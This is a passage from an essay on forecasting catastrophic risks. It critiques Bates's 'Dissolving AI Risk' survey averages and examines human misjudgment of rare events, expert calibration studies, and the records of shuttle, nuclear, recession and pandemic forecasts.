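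Sandberg and colleagues then drew each of the nine probabilities at random from its range, many times. The galaxy was empty in 21% of the simulations. The average number of civilisations was still 100, but a minority of crowded galaxies accounted for most of it, and the typical galaxy had only about nine.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" estimates the number of civilisations in the galaxy from published figures for quantities such as the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins. It picks one published figure for each quantity at random, multiplies them, and repeats this many times. The average result was 53 million civilisations and the median was 100, but 30% of the results were below one. Allowing for uncertainty made an empty galaxy much more likely without making the expected number of civilisations small.

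### Dissolving AI risk

In 2022 Alex Bates, a health economist who also posts as Froolow, applied this method to AI. He was entering a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that offered prizes for changing its mind about AI risk. The fund put the chance of catastrophe from AI, once powerful AI exists, at 15%, and would have considered a drop to 3% a major change.

For *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. He asked them for the probability of each of six steps, adapted from Carlsmith's, that would lead to a catastrophe caused by an AI that people can't control. Multiplying the average answers for the steps gave 18.7%. When he asked for the overall risk directly, the average answer was 23.2%.

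He then ran 5,000 simulations. In each one he picked one respondent's answer at random for the first step, another for the second, and so on, and multiplied the six answers. His headline figure for the risk was 1.6%, and just over half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%.

Most worlds came out so low because one small probability makes the whole product small, and a large one can't make up for it. If four steps each have a 60% chance and a fifth has 10%, the product is already down to 1.3%. The sixth step can't raise it, since no probability is higher than 100%. With six steps, there is a good chance of drawing at least one low answer.

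### Three averages

Whether the headline should be 1.6% depends on how we average the simulated worlds. Suppose we live in one of five equally likely worlds, with disaster risks of 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 40%.

| Average | How to calculate it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Add the five risks and divide by five | 10.6% |
| Median | Take the middle risk | 2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Multiply the five odds, take the fifth root, and convert back to a probability | 2.7% |

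The chance of disaster is the mean risk across possible worlds, for the same reason that calibration depends on the average probability. If the median is 2%, half the worlds have a risk of 2% or less, but disaster would happen in far more than 2% of them. The geometric mean of odds, which is equivalent to averaging log-odds, can also be far below the mean risk.

Independent uncertainty about the steps does not change the mean of their product. If X and Y are independent,

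mean of XY = mean of X × mean of Y.

Suppose disaster needs two steps, each with a 50% chance, so the risk is 25%. Now suppose each chance is either 10% or 90%, but we don't know which. The four possible combinations are equally likely, with risks of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. The median risk falls to 9% and the geometric mean of the odds falls to the equivalent of a 12.5% risk, but the mean risk is still 25%.

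The same thing happened in Bates's simulation. He summarised the 5,000 worlds with the geometric mean of odds, which gave 1.6%, but their ordinary mean was 9.65%. When a reader asked him to multiply the ordinary means of the six steps instead of simulating, he got almost the same figure, 9.74%.

The original 18.7% was higher because Bates had also used the geometric mean of odds to average the answers for each step. Most people thought most of the steps were likely, and answers very close to 100% pulled those averages up. After he multiplied the steps, many of the results were close to zero and pulled their average down. The estimate fell from 18.7% to 1.6% because he took this kind of average after multiplying the steps instead of before. The simulated uncertainty did not lower the mean.

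Another reader noticed that Bates's results ruled out 1.6% as the chance of catastrophe. About 7.6% of the simulated worlds had a risk above 35%, so the overall chance must be at least 2.7%, even if the risk in every other world is zero.

Bates replied that he only weakly preferred the geometric mean of odds, which has a good record for combining different people's forecasts. He cared more about the distribution than about any average. He compared the situation to owning a house in a neighbourhood where one electrician did terrible work. The houses this electrician wired have a 50% chance of fire each year, and the others have 1%. An owner who knows only the 10% average might buy expensive insurance, but would do better to find out who did the wiring. Similarly, Bates thought funders should spend more on learning whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world.

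That is good advice about what to investigate, but until the owner finds out about the wiring, the chance of fire is still 10%.

### When the steps go together

Bates's simulation could combine a pessimist's answer for one step with an optimist's answer for the next, which causes the same problem as averaging Carlsmith's reviewers step by step. One critic of the essay imagined two forecasters, Aida, who gives every step a 10% chance, and Bjorn, who gives every step 99%. Aida's answers multiply to an overall risk of one in a million, and Bjorn's to about 94%. If each forecaster is equally likely to be right, the risk is 47%. But if we mix their answers step by step, the mean falls to 2.6%.

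People in the survey differed in this way too, though not as much. When Bates multiplied each person's own six answers and took the ordinary mean of the results, he got about 17.3%, compared with 9.65% from the simulation. He thought the difference wasn't large enough to undermine his approach. But if we use the survey to answer the Future Fund's question, 17% seems much more defensible than 1.6%, and it is slightly above the fund's own estimate.

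The 1.6% also depended on a few very low answers. At another reader's suggestion, Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers for each step, and the geometric mean of odds rose to about 7%.

### Changing the structure

Critics also objected to the structure of Bates's model, which assumes that catastrophe happens only if all six steps occur. If he had run the same kind of simulation on a list of things that must go right for survival, like Soares's, most of the simulated worlds would probably have ended in catastrophe. Bates agreed that structure mattered, and said his results held only under quite specific assumptions about it.

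In a later essay, Bates changed the structure of the six-step model, which ignores timing and so can't represent people solving alignment before an AI causes a catastrophe. He turned it into a race between three outcomes: an AI catastrophe, a complete solution to alignment, and an unrelated disaster such as a nuclear war or a pandemic. He kept the probability of each step fixed, drew the dates from his survey, and took whichever outcome came first as the result.

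The risk of catastrophe from an uncontrolled AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7% when the model allowed for uncertainty in its inputs. The respondents' median dates put catastrophe between 2054 and 2057 and alignment in 2060, so a model that used only those dates would always have alignment arriving too late. But about a fifth of respondents expected alignment first, and once the dates could vary, it sometimes did come first. The threshold rule applies here too, because spread in the dates raised the chance of an outcome that the central dates had ruled out. Some of the reduction, however, came from other disasters happening first.

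Bates optimistically assumed that solving alignment would remove the danger completely and permanently. Other changes to the structure could raise the risk. His first essay in effect considered only the AI that comes closest to causing a catastrophe, and he acknowledged that containing one system might not contain the next. If 20 systems each had an independent 1.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 28%.

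## Do people judge rare events too likely or too unlikely?

Most forecasts of catastrophe depend at some step on people's judgments of probability. Bates's simulation drew its numbers from a survey, and Carlsmith's six probabilities were his own judgments. If people always judged rare events too likely, or always too unlikely, we could correct the forecasts for that error. Psychologists have found both errors, and part of the disagreement comes from how they sorted their data.

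### Guessing how many people die of what

The best-known evidence that people overestimate rare dangers comes from *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978). In one experiment, 74 people recruited through a campus newspaper advertisement estimated how many Americans die per year from each of 41 causes. To give them a sense of scale, the researchers told one group that motor vehicle accidents kill 50,000 people a year and the other that electrocution kills 1,000.

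| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Estimate, group told 50,000 | Estimate, group told 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Floods | 205 | 863 | 627 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

These estimates are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few enormous guesses. Both groups far overestimated the rarest causes and far underestimated the most common ones. The first group's estimate for botulism was about 190 times the true figure, and its estimate for heart disease was about 1/28 of the true figure.

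People who know little about the individual causes tend to give all of them similar, middling numbers. Leaving out smallpox, which had killed nobody, the true figures ran from 1 death to 1.7 million, while the first group's estimates ran only from 38 to about 87,000. The rule about fallbacks would lead us to expect this. Someone who knows nothing specific about botulism falls back on the number they would give for a typical cause of death, which is much too high for botulism and much too low for heart disease.

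The point where people went from overestimating deaths to underestimating them depended on the reference figure they were given. It was about 800 deaths a year for the first group and about 250 for the second, which was given a much smaller figure. Both groups underestimated deaths from asthma, even though it killed only about one American in 109,000 each year. "Rare" in this experiment therefore means rare compared with the other causes on the list. The results don't show that people overestimate every probability below some fixed level, so they are no reason to lower a 1% estimate of catastrophe just because 1% is small.

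Lichtenstein and colleagues also thought that people overestimate dramatic deaths because the news is full of them. The local newspaper reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides, although suicide was more common. In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) checked this claim against two later studies from Germany and Switzerland. The media overreported dramatic deaths in all three countries, but only the American participants of 1978 reliably overestimated them. Pachur compared how people ranked the causes, so his result doesn't affect the finding that they overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones. It does weaken the popular argument for dismissing a frightening forecast because people fear whatever they see on the news.

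Telling people that estimates were wrong, without saying in which direction, did little to help them correct the estimates. Lichtenstein and colleagues showed 56 students 19 pairs of causes of death, with an earlier group's estimates of how many times as many people one cause killed as the other. They told the students that every estimate was badly wrong, and gave about half of them an explanation of how news coverage and vivid memories distort such judgments. When the students tried to improve the estimates, those with the explanation got closer to the truth 54% of the time, and those without it 52%.

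### Learning from experience

*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes decisions from description, such as those we make after reading a weather forecast or a drug leaflet, from decisions from experience, such as whether to cross a busy street or back up a hard drive. People tend to give rare outcomes too much weight when they read the odds, but the paper argues that they give them too little when they have to learn the odds by sampling.

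In an earlier experiment by Barron and Erev (2003), participants chose repeatedly between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. They took the gamble 60% of the time, although its average loss was slightly larger. When they could instead win 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of winning 32, they took the gamble only 28% of the time, although its average gain was slightly larger. In both cases they behaved as if the 10% outcome were less likely than it was.

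Small samples can explain at least some of the underweighting of rare events. Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening on each try, and many people try ten times. About 60% of them will never see it, and the rest will see it in at least 10% of their tries. The average frequency across everyone is still 5%, so most people can underestimate the event even when the group's average estimate is right. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, credit this explanation to Fox and Hadar (2006), but argue that people underweight rare events more than sampling error can explain.

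The same arithmetic applies to disasters. If a plant has a 1% chance of a serious accident each year, someone who works there for 30 years has a 74% chance of never seeing one. People who judge a danger by their own uneventful careers will mostly underestimate it. But these experiments measured choices, and a choice doesn't reveal exactly what someone believes. Someone can know there is a 10% chance of losing 32 points and still take the risk.

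### How noise creates a bias

The average of many estimates can be too high even if the people making them don't lean either way. Suppose the true chance of an accident is 1 in 1,000, and half of the judges say 1 in 100 while the other half say 1 in 10,000. Each is wrong by a factor of ten, but their average is about 1 in 200, five times the true figure, because the high guesses contribute almost all of the total.

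*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) describes a case in which researchers asked 48 experts on food-borne illness how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200, but the average of the experts' middle estimates was 533.

So far we have started from the true probability and asked what people say. A forecast's reader has to estimate the true probability from the stated one, and noise can then have the opposite effect. Suppose half of all possible accidents have a true chance of 1 in 1,000 and half have a chance of 1 in 100,000, and every judgment is again ten times too high or too low. The accidents that people judge to be 1 in 10,000 are then an even mixture of both kinds. Their true chance averages about 1 in 2,000, so the stated figure is about five times too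 low.

This result depends on the mixture. If the 1-in-100,000 accidents are a hundred times as common as the others, those put at 1 in 10,000 have an average chance of only about 1 in 50,000, so the stated figure is five times too high. If they are only ten times as common, the two effects cancel. So even when we know how noisy a judge is, we have the same problem as the inspector who found corrosion at a plant: we can't tell which way to correct a low estimate without knowing the base rate.

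Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, used random error to explain why two groups of psychologists had reached opposite conclusions. We can see how with 500 imaginary events, 100 at each of five true probabilities (10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%). A judge gets most of them right, but puts 20 of each 100 one step too high and 20 one step too low. The judge never says less than 10% or more than 90%, so any mistakes about the 10% events are too high and any about the 90% events are too low.

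| How we sort the judgments | Low end | High end | The judge looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| By true probability | Events with a true chance of 10% get an average estimate of 14% | Events with a true chance of 90% get an average estimate of 86% | Underconfident |
| By stated probability | Events put at 10% happen 14% of the time | Events put at 90% happen 86% of the time | Overconfident |

Both rows describe the same 500 judgments. Researchers who studied how people revise their opinions usually knew the true probabilities and sorted the judgments by them, and they found underconfidence. Researchers who studied calibration sorted by the probabilities people stated and found overconfidence.

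This makes it risky to infer from a calibration chart that people tend to be overconfident. The cause matters less to someone using the forecasts, because the judge's next 10% should be adjusted to 14% whether the error comes from overconfidence or noise. Lichtenstein and colleagues, by contrast, sorted causes of death by the true number of deaths. They showed that people give high estimates for causes that kill very few, but not whether a cause that someone *thinks* kills very few really kills more or fewer than that person estimates.

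### How often experts' ranges miss

Studies of stated ranges are more useful for correcting a forecast because they start from what people said. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999) report in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* that when experts and lay people give ranges that should contain the true value 98% of the time, 20–45% of true values typically fall outside.

Physicists have a similar record with their own measurements. In *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) counted how often a new measurement of a quantity such as the speed of light differed from the old one by more than 2.3 times the old one's standard deviation. That should happen about 2% of the time if the errors follow a bell curve and the physicists have judged their size correctly. According to Hammitt and Shlyakhter, it happened about 10% to 40% of the time.

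Large errors are more common than a bell curve predicts, by a factor that grows with the size of the error. Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, compared 340 old measurements in particle and nuclear physics with much more precise later ones. Between 15% and 30% of the old values were off by more than two standard deviations, instead of the expected 5%. About 5% were off by more than four, roughly 700 times the predicted rate. These figures exclude errors of more than ten standard deviations, so the full record was worse. Shlyakhter suggests that such errors arise because scientists misjudge the standard deviation itself, by a different amount each time. Taleb's argument about errors in the error rate describes the same mechanism.

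Forecasts about society did worse than estimates in physics. Shlyakhter compared the United Nations' 1973 projections of national populations with the figures for 1985, and American energy projections with the outcomes in 1990. In the curve that best fits these errors, almost half of the outcomes lie more than two standard deviations from the forecast. The forecasters hadn't said how often the outcome should fall between their low and high figures, so he assumed 68% of the time. Assuming a higher percentage would have made the forecasts look worse. The energy forecasts made in 1987 were generally closer than those made in 1983, but their ranges were also narrower, and the outcomes fell outside them about as often.

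*Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016), a much larger study, reports similar results. It compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities to see how often two measurements of the same quantity disagree by more than their stated uncertainties allow. A disagreement of more than five standard deviations should occur less than once in a million comparisons.

| Type of measurement | Disagreements of more than five standard deviations |
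|---|---|
| Bell curve prediction | 0.00006% |
| Medical research | 2.0% |
| Particle physics | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 3.3% |
| Physical constants | 7.8% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 12% |

In the comparisons between laboratories, nobody knew the expected answer or what the other laboratories had found, so the disagreements can't come from publishing only the striking results. Some errors come from causes that nobody would think to include. For about five years, physicists at a collider near Geneva didn't realise that current leaking from a local electric railway was flowing through their equipment, disturbing its magnetic field and affecting their measurements of a particle's mass.

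These studies show that experts give ranges that are too narrow. As in the warming example, widening a range raises the estimated chance of a disaster that would happen only at an extreme value, and lowers the estimated chance of one that would happen even at the central estimate.

Some experts do much better. Hammitt and Shlyakhter cite weather forecasters, whose probabilities of rain match how often it rains, and doctors, who are reasonably good at estimating whether patients will survive. Weather forecasters make many similar forecasts and soon find out whether they were right, two advantages that people who forecast catastrophes don't have.

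### Testing experts before trusting them

When there is no long record, researchers can test experts on questions from their own field. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a widely used method for this called structured expert judgment. Each expert gives a middle estimate and a 90% range for several quantities whose true values the organisers know or will soon learn. For a well-calibrated expert, 5% of the true values should fall below the range, 5% above it, and 90% inside, split equally on either side of the middle estimate.

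*Convolution of Scale Invariant Continuous Ranked Probability Scores* (Nane and Cooke, 2023) used 6,761 such forecasts from 526 experts. To test whether some experts are really better than others, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi shuffled the answers at random among the members of each panel, so that any remaining differences between members were due to luck. The chance of getting differences as large as the real ones this way was about one in a million or less. Experts in the same field can therefore differ a great deal in how far we should trust their ranges.

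Experts' errors also have fat tails. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) examined 10,189 forecasts from 698 experts and found that the average percentage error never stabilized as he added more forecasts, because ever larger errors kept appearing. For one very small quantity, a panel's average estimate was wrong by a factor of about 100 million. Percentage errors exaggerate mistakes about small quantities, but we care about small quantities when we estimate rare disasters.

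The tests are short, however. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) covers 45 of these studies, which had between 7 and 21 test questions each, with a median of 10. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time would still have a 38% chance of missing no more than two of ten independent questions, which would look respectable. The most extreme figures that most of these experts give are their 5th and 95th percentiles, so the tests don't measure how well they would judge a 1% chance.

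### How many forecasts would test a 1% chance?

Forecasting tournaments, in which people give probabilities for questions about the near future, provide longer records. The table shows about how many questions we would need to detect that someone's low forecasts are wrong by a factor of three, with about a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real error.

| Stated probability | Questions needed if the true rate is three times higher | Questions needed if the true rate is three times lower |
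|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 180 |
| 1% | 300 | 900 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 9 million |

A short record is better at showing that forecasts of rare events are too low than that they are too high. If 300 events are each forecast at 1% and the forecasts are right, we expect three to happen, and there is only about a 3% chance that seven or more will. If the true chance is 3%, there is about an 80% chance of seven or more. Showing that forecasts are too high takes about three times as many questions, because we have to wait for events that mostly don't happen.

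A tournament with several hundred questions can check forecasts of around 5% if enough of the questions get forecasts that low. It can detect only large errors in forecasts of 1%, and it can barely test forecasts of 0.1%. Adding more forecasters doesn't help much, because a thousand forecasts of the same war can be checked against only one outcome. Related questions also add little, since 50 questions that a single crisis would decide provide much less evidence than 50 questions about separate crises.

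The scoring makes this worse. Tournaments often score a forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an event has a 0.1% chance. A forecaster who says 1% is wrong by a factor of ten, but this worsens their expected score by only 0.00008. Someone who says 60% when the chance is 50% worsens theirs by 0.01, more than 100 times as much. So even superforecasters, people with an exceptionally accurate record in these tournaments, could rank at the top while giving every rare event ten times its true probability.

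A good score doesn't guarantee calibration at higher probabilities either. Nane and Cooke imagine two people who forecast rain for 1,000 days. The first is perfectly calibrated. When the second gives a chance below 50%, it never rains, and otherwise it always does. On a similar scale, where higher is better, the second forecaster scores 0.84 and the first 0.67, because the second is better at telling wet days from dry ones. We would learn more about the risk of a disaster from the second forecaster's warnings, but only after correcting the numbers.

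Forecasters have to state probabilities before they can build a track record. According to *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the extensive news coverage of H5N1 bird flu never included an estimate of how likely a pandemic was. When no pandemic came, nobody could tell whether officials had expected one or had been warning about a small chance of something terrible.

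No realistic record could confirm that someone's one-in-a-million forecasts are right. A person who made ten independent forecasts every day would need about 820 years to make three million. Showing that such forecasts are wrong is easier. If someone gives each of a thousand independent events a one-in-a-million chance and even one of them happens, the forecasts were almost certainly too low, since there would be only a 0.1% chance of that if they were right.

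Bailey's comparisons come closest to such a test. Disagreements that should have been rarer than one in a million happened at least 2% of the time in all the main fields he studied. Scientists who publish a standard deviation don't usually make claims about errors five times as large, so this result mainly discredits tiny probabilities calculated from the tail of a bell curve. An engineer might instead reach one in a million by multiplying the measured failure rates of two separate safety valves, each of which fails once in a thousand uses. A few thousand tests are enough to check both rates, but it is much harder to check that the valves fail independently, which was also the difficulty with the collider's layered safety arguments.

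## Where disasters have been counted, were the forecasts too high or too low?

Experiments can't settle whether forecasts of real disasters are too high or too low, because participants lack the incentives of real forecasters, who may have a rocket to launch or a budget to defend. But a few fields have had enough accidents, slumps or epidemics to compare the forecasts with what happened.

### The Space Shuttle

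NASA flew the Space Shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two shuttles, each with seven people aboard. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, when a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets leaked burning gas. Columbia broke up on its way home in February 2003, because a piece of insulating foam had punctured its wing during launch.

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the Challenger disaster. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, he pointed out, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

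The chance of losing two or more shuttles in 135 flights would have been about one in a million if the managers had been right, and 39% if the engineers had been.

The managers did not base their figure on the record of earlier rockets. A safety officer had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rocket flights had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design, and that great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. NASA replied that the shuttle, unlike those rockets, carried people, so its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether NASA meant that the chance was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

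NASA did have to estimate the risk when a shuttle was due to launch a space probe containing plutonium. According to Jones's *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, the first study found that boosters of this type had failed about once in 40 launches. NASA set that rate aside and assumed 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000, based on "engineering judgment".

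Successful flights then made the managers more confident than they should have been. On earlier flights hot gas had eroded the booster seals, in one case to a third of the depth at which a seal would fail, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared the erosion to a crack that forms a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge under its normal load. The bridge is still standing, but its designers meant it to have no cracks, so they must have misunderstood something.

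NASA later recalculated the risk of the early flights, using what it had learned in 30 years. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk hardly fell during the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with the most dangerous faults. It fell substantially only after events such as the two accidents, and ended up almost ten times lower than it began. According to a newspaper account quoted in *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (Westgard, 2011), the risk was 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, which ended with the Challenger disaster. By these figures, even the engineers had underestimated the risk by a factor of about ten.

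The new figures may be too high, because anyone who knows how NASA lost two shuttles will give a lot of weight to the faults that caused the losses. If the figures are right, NASA had only about a 7% chance of completing the 24 flights before the Challenger disaster without losing a shuttle.

In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett estimate the risk that a detailed analysis would have given just before Challenger flew, by taking the recalculated risk and removing what the two accidents had taught. They put the real risk at about five times that figure. NASA already knew that cold could make the seals fail and that foam could damage the orbiter, so most of the missing risk came from dangers it had underrated rather than ones nobody had thought of.

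A factor of five is a serious error, but if we accept the recalculation, the managers were wrong by a factor of about 10,000, nearly all of it from ignoring the available evidence. NASA's analyses after Challenger were much more accurate. NASA estimated the risk at 1 in 131 in 1995 and 1 in 234 in 1998, while the actual loss rate over the whole programme was 1 in 68. Williams, Ross and Nieberding, in *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, blame much of the remaining optimism on leaving out human mistakes. In 1999, for example, a Titan rocket left a military satellite in a useless orbit because someone had typed a 0 instead of a 1 in an exponent in its software, and none of the checks caught it.

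The forecast for the earlier Apollo programme was far too pessimistic. Jones describes a NASA analysis that put the chance of landing people on the Moon and bringing them home at "less than 5 percent". NASA's head feared the number would do irreparable harm and stopped such analyses, when NASA could have improved them instead. Six of the seven attempted landings then succeeded, and the crew of the other, Apollo 13, got home alive. Six successes would have been almost impossible if each mission had only a 5% chance. Jones argues that NASA designed the shuttle without a proper estimate of its risk because of this experience with Apollo.

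Benjamin and colleagues also provide a base rate for first attempts, which a forecaster needs when a project gets only one try. Of 19 rocket families that first flew between 1957 and 1998, five failed on their first launch. Across each family's first five launches, about 28% failed, compared with about 7% of all launches. A forecaster who applied the 7% rate to a new rocket would have expected only about a quarter of the early failures.

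### Nuclear reactors

Nuclear engineers estimate the risk of an accident using probabilistic risk assessment. They list the ways equipment and operators can fail, estimate how often each failure happens, and work out which combinations would damage the reactor. The main result is the core-damage frequency, which is the number of times per year of operation they expect a reactor's fuel to overheat so badly that it could release dangerous amounts of radioactivity.

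The first full analysis of this kind, the American *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, predicted one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. By the end of 2012 the world's commercial reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years, and Benjamin and colleagues count three accidents in that time, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one in 5,000 reactor-years, or four times the predicted rate. If the prediction had been right for all these reactors, the chance of three or more accidents would have been about 4%.

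Only one of the three, Fukushima, came from a danger that the 1975 study had covered. At Three Mile Island the operators couldn't tell what was happening because the control room had poor instruments, and the study had not allowed for that. At Chernobyl the operators did things that no risk analysis of the time considered. If we count only the kinds of accident the study covered, the rate is one in 15,000 reactor-years, close to the forecast. One accident is very little evidence, but it suggests that the study's main weakness was the dangers it left out.

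Other people count differently, and they get different gaps.

| What is counted | Core-damage accidents | Reactor-years per accident |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial reactors worldwide, with Fukushima as three accidents (Raju) | 8 | 1,900 |
| The same, with Fukushima as one (Raju) | 6 | 2,500 |
| The three best-known accidents (Benjamin and colleagues) | 3 | 5,000 |
| American reactors only (Siu and colleagues) | 1 | 3,800 |
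| Calculated average for American plants (Siu and colleagues) | – | 20,000 |

*Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) includes smaller meltdowns, such as two at Saint-Laurent in France, and counts the three meltdowns at Fukushima as three accidents. That is right for calculating an average rate per reactor, since all three reactors also count towards the total years of operation. But one tsunami struck all three, so they provide much less evidence than three separate accidents would.

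In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a report for the American nuclear regulator, Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) object to any worldwide count of reactor accidents. They say it treats every reactor as identical, although calculated risks differ more than tenfold among American plants alone, and ignores the improvements made after each accident. They still think a large gap between the count and the calculated risks is a good reason for analysts to re-examine their methods.

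The American record alone can't show that the American calculations are too low. If every plant had always had the current average risk of one in 20,000 a year, the chance of at least one accident in the 3,840 reactor-years of American operation would have been 17%. The single accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, also came before many of the improvements that lowered the calculated risk.

Raju mainly disputes the much smaller risk that manufacturers claim for new designs. The French company Areva calculated one core-damage accident in 1.4 million reactor-years for its reactor, the American company Westinghouse one in 2 million, and Indian officials one in 10 million for Russian reactors at Kudankulam. Raju calculates that rates this low are all but impossible given the accidents so far. This holds in his model even when safety improves steadily over time, up to fiftyfold.

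Raju has shown that the manufacturers' rates can't be right for the reactors that have already run. But the manufacturers were describing new reactors, and the ones that melted in 2011 dated from the 1970s. A model in which safety improves from year to year doesn't fully separate old designs from new ones. Raju's count is therefore a strong reason to distrust the method behind the manufacturers' figures, but it doesn't test the figures directly, which would take millions of reactor-years.

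He also finds it telling that manufacturers refuse to accept liability for accidents in India. If the risk at Kudankulam were one in 10 million, insurance for the maximum compensation allowed by Indian law should cost about 2,500 rupees a year, a trivial amount for a power station. Manufacturers may have other reasons to avoid liability, such as distrust of foreign courts, but it is fair to ask why they don't buy the insurance.

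In *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants “So Safe”?*, Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared calculated accident frequencies for 11 Japanese reactors with those for American reactors of the same generation and broadly similar design. The Japanese frequencies were about ten times lower on average. One major safety facility added after Fukushima might explain a factor of about two, but Japanese analysts also use lower failure rates for parts such as emergency generators and make different modelling choices. Narukawa and colleagues conclude that a low calculated frequency does not directly measure how safe a plant is.

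The errors may be larger for costly accidents in general. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) estimates that nuclear accidents costing more than a billion dollars happen about 100 times as often as the industry's calculations imply. Many such accidents damage equipment without melting the core, so the core-damage figures aren't necessarily wrong by the same factor.

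### What an incomplete list does to the total

If a reactor can melt through cause A or cause B, then

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

If either cause A or cause B can melt a reactor, the probability of a meltdown is P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B). This can't be smaller than P(A), because P(A and B) is never larger than P(B). An analyst who estimates P(A) correctly but leaves out B will calculate a risk that is either too low or exactly right.

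Forecasts are also too low when they ignore that several safeguards can fail for the same reason. In 1966 General Electric calculated a one-in-a-million yearly chance of catastrophe for its reactors by assuming that three systems, each of which failed once in a hundred years, would fail independently. Raju gives a more extreme example from Fukushima, which had 13 backup generators. If each had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, and they failed independently, the chance of exactly 12 failing together would be about 1 in 100 billion. The tsunami disabled 12 of them at once.

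Cautious assumptions, by contrast, push risk estimates up. Siu and colleagues explain that analysts often start with pessimistic assumptions about every scenario and refine only those that look important, so the rest may remain overstated. At first, experts also had to guess how often the events that start accidents would happen, and later records showed that they had guessed too high. An analyst who overlooks a way to stop an accident, such as operators improvising a water supply, will also overstate the risk.

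Whether the estimate is too high or too low depends on the sizes of these errors. Suppose the listed failures really cause 5 accidents per million reactor-years, but cautious assumptions double the estimate to 10. If unlisted failures cause another 20, the true rate is 25 and the estimate is too low. If they cause only 2, the true rate is 7 and the estimate is too high.

We can't show by logic alone that engineers underestimate risk. The evidence is that shuttle and reactor accidents were both more frequent than the best-known calculations implied. For calculations made with some care, the actual accident rate was usually two to ten times the estimate.

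### Recessions

Economists have had far more practice forecasting recessions than engineers have had forecasting meltdowns. An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, compared growth forecasts with outcomes in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. Of the 153 recessions, private economists' average forecasts in April of the year before predicted only five (BNN Bloomberg, 2019). Over a longer period, even the International Monetary Fund's forecasts from the spring of the year when a slump occurred predicted fewer than a quarter of the slumps.

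These counts look bad partly because of the form of the forecasts. An economist who publishes a single figure for next year's growth usually picks one near the middle of the range they consider plausible. These countries were in recession in only about one year in ten. A forecaster who gave every country a 10% chance of recession every year could be perfectly calibrated and still publish a positive growth figure every time.

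The way forecasts change during the year is better evidence of a real error. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* finds that economists usually realise that a recession year will be unusual but greatly underestimate the slump until the year is nearly over. They also revise their forecasts slowly in ordinary years and miss strong booms as well as recessions. The study links this to William Nordhaus's 1987 suggestion that forecasters are reluctant to absorb news, good or bad.

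So economists' forecasts seem to stay too close to ordinary growth, which makes them too high before a slump and too low before a boom. A reader can correct for this by moving the forecast further in the direction of recent news, which won't always be towards disaster.

Economists have also predicted recessions that never came. In October 2022, a Bloomberg Economics model estimated a 100% chance of an American recession within a year. The economy grew by more than 2% in 2023.

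### Epidemics

In April 2020, during Britain's first COVID-19 lockdown, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts, such as epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 members of the public to forecast the course of the pandemic. They published the results in 2021 in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* The typical expert expected about 30,000 people in the United Kingdom to die of the disease by the end of the year, and the typical member of the public expected about 25,000, but about 75,000 died.

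The participants also gave ranges that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the right answer. Across four questions, the experts' ranges contained it 45% of the time on average. Members of the public did considerably worse, even those who were good with numbers.

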